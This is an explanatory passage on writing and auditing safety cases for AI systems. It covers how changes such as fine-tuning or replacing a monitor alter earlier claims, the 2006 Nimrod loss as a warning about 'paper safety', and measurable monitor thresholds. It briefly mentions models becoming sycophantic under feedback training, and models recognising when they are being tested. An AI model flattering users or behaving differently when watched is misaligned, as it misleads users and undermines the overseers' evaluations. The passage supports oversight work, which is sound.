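| The developer fine-tunes the model on new conversations | The contents of the new data, and both rates | Whether the old claim about the filter still covers everything the model has learned from |
| The company replaces the monitor | The rate of detection, and how often it blocks urgent medical answers | Whether the new monitor reads every answer before the user does |

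The claim about the training data is still true after the first change, but it provides less protection. A company that re-examined only claims that had become false would miss this.

A change can also lower one risk and raise another. ISO/IEC advise taking care that a measure against one risk doesn't create an intolerable new one. Feakins and colleagues give the example of training on human feedback, which can reduce harmful output but make a model more sycophantic (readier to tell users what they want to hear). In safety engineering, a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept a remaining risk like this or spend more on reducing it. The auditor should be able to find that person's name and the reasons for the decision.

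### An aircraft that was "safe anyway"

A Royal Air Force Nimrod was lost in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked or overflowed around the time of refuelling in flight and caught fire on a hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence had drawn up in the years before the accident. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case had missed the key dangers. He found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and that their work had become largely paperwork.

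If an auditor had asked what "safe" meant in that assumption, the answer would have been something like "it has not had this kind of accident so far". That describes the past, and it is weaker evidence about rare accidents than it sounds. If a type of aircraft had a certain kind of fire once in every 10,000 flights on average, there would still be about a 14 per cent chance of 20,000 flights without one.

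The question about configuration would have been more damaging. Haddon-Cave traced the danger partly to changes made after the Nimrod entered service, including the in-flight refuelling equipment added in the 1980s. Some of the 30 years of successful flying was therefore done without that equipment. Adding it was also a reason to re-examine any earlier conclusion about where fuel could go and what could ignite it.

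The linking premise was that an aircraft with a long record of successful flights must have a tolerable risk of fire. This is easy to doubt once it is written down. It seems to have persisted because people brought it to the work as an attitude and didn't need to state it as a claim in any document.

Asking good questions might not have been enough. The project had an independent adviser, whom Haddon-Cave criticised along with the manufacturer and the ministry's team. If an auditor shares the assumption that a system is safe anyway, they may ask every question on the list and accept the first answer to each.

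Haddon-Cave also recommended calling the documents "risk cases", which applies the advice to drop the word "safe" to the name of the document itself. A team writing a safety case may look for evidence that its system is safe, whereas writing a risk case at least makes the team start with what could go wrong. According to Feakins and colleagues, authorities including the Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them.

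### Whether exact wording becomes paperwork

The Nimrod's history suggests an objection to wording safety claims this carefully. A company could rewrite every claim with a property, a threshold and a linking premise, fill in the numbers, and produce a longer document that nobody uses. Its staff would have less time to look for hazards. Exact thresholds might even lead teams to work towards the figures and neglect dangers that are hard to quantify.

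Safety engineers are familiar with safety cases that become a bureaucratic exercise and rubber-stamp a conclusion. Feakins and colleagues call this "paper safety" and cite Tim Kelly's 2008 critique of safety cases as "shelf-ware". They also discuss a criticism by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. This is a fair description of good practice, but Greenblatt could answer that companies under pressure won't necessarily follow it.

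Habli and colleagues put more weight on people's attitudes than on documents. They regard a safety case as a shared way of thinking about safety, and expect a company that adopts the method without that thinking to produce only paperwork. If they are right, better wording can't make up for authors who don't take the safety case seriously.

Vague wording makes paperwork easier, because a manager can approve "the monitoring is safe" without anybody testing the monitor. The claim "the monitor blocks at least 90 per cent of the model's harmful answers" requires somebody to collect such answers and run the monitor on them, or else make up a number. Making up a number is more serious than signing a vague sentence, and easier for an auditor to expose.

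An auditor can also limit the burden by focusing on the claims that the top claim depends on most, since loose wording in a minor claim will rarely cause serious harm. For the online assistant, these include the claimed rate at which the monitor catches the model's own harmful answers and the premise that people can use the model only through the website. The auditor might pick one of these claims, ask the team what result would make them abandon it, and then look for that result.

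Companies are less likely to ignore a threshold if crossing it has consequences. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines include blocking thresholds for how often models recognise that they are being tested, as well as alerts that automatically pause a training run. A company that adopts such rules may still be tempted to set the thresholds at levels no model will ever reach.
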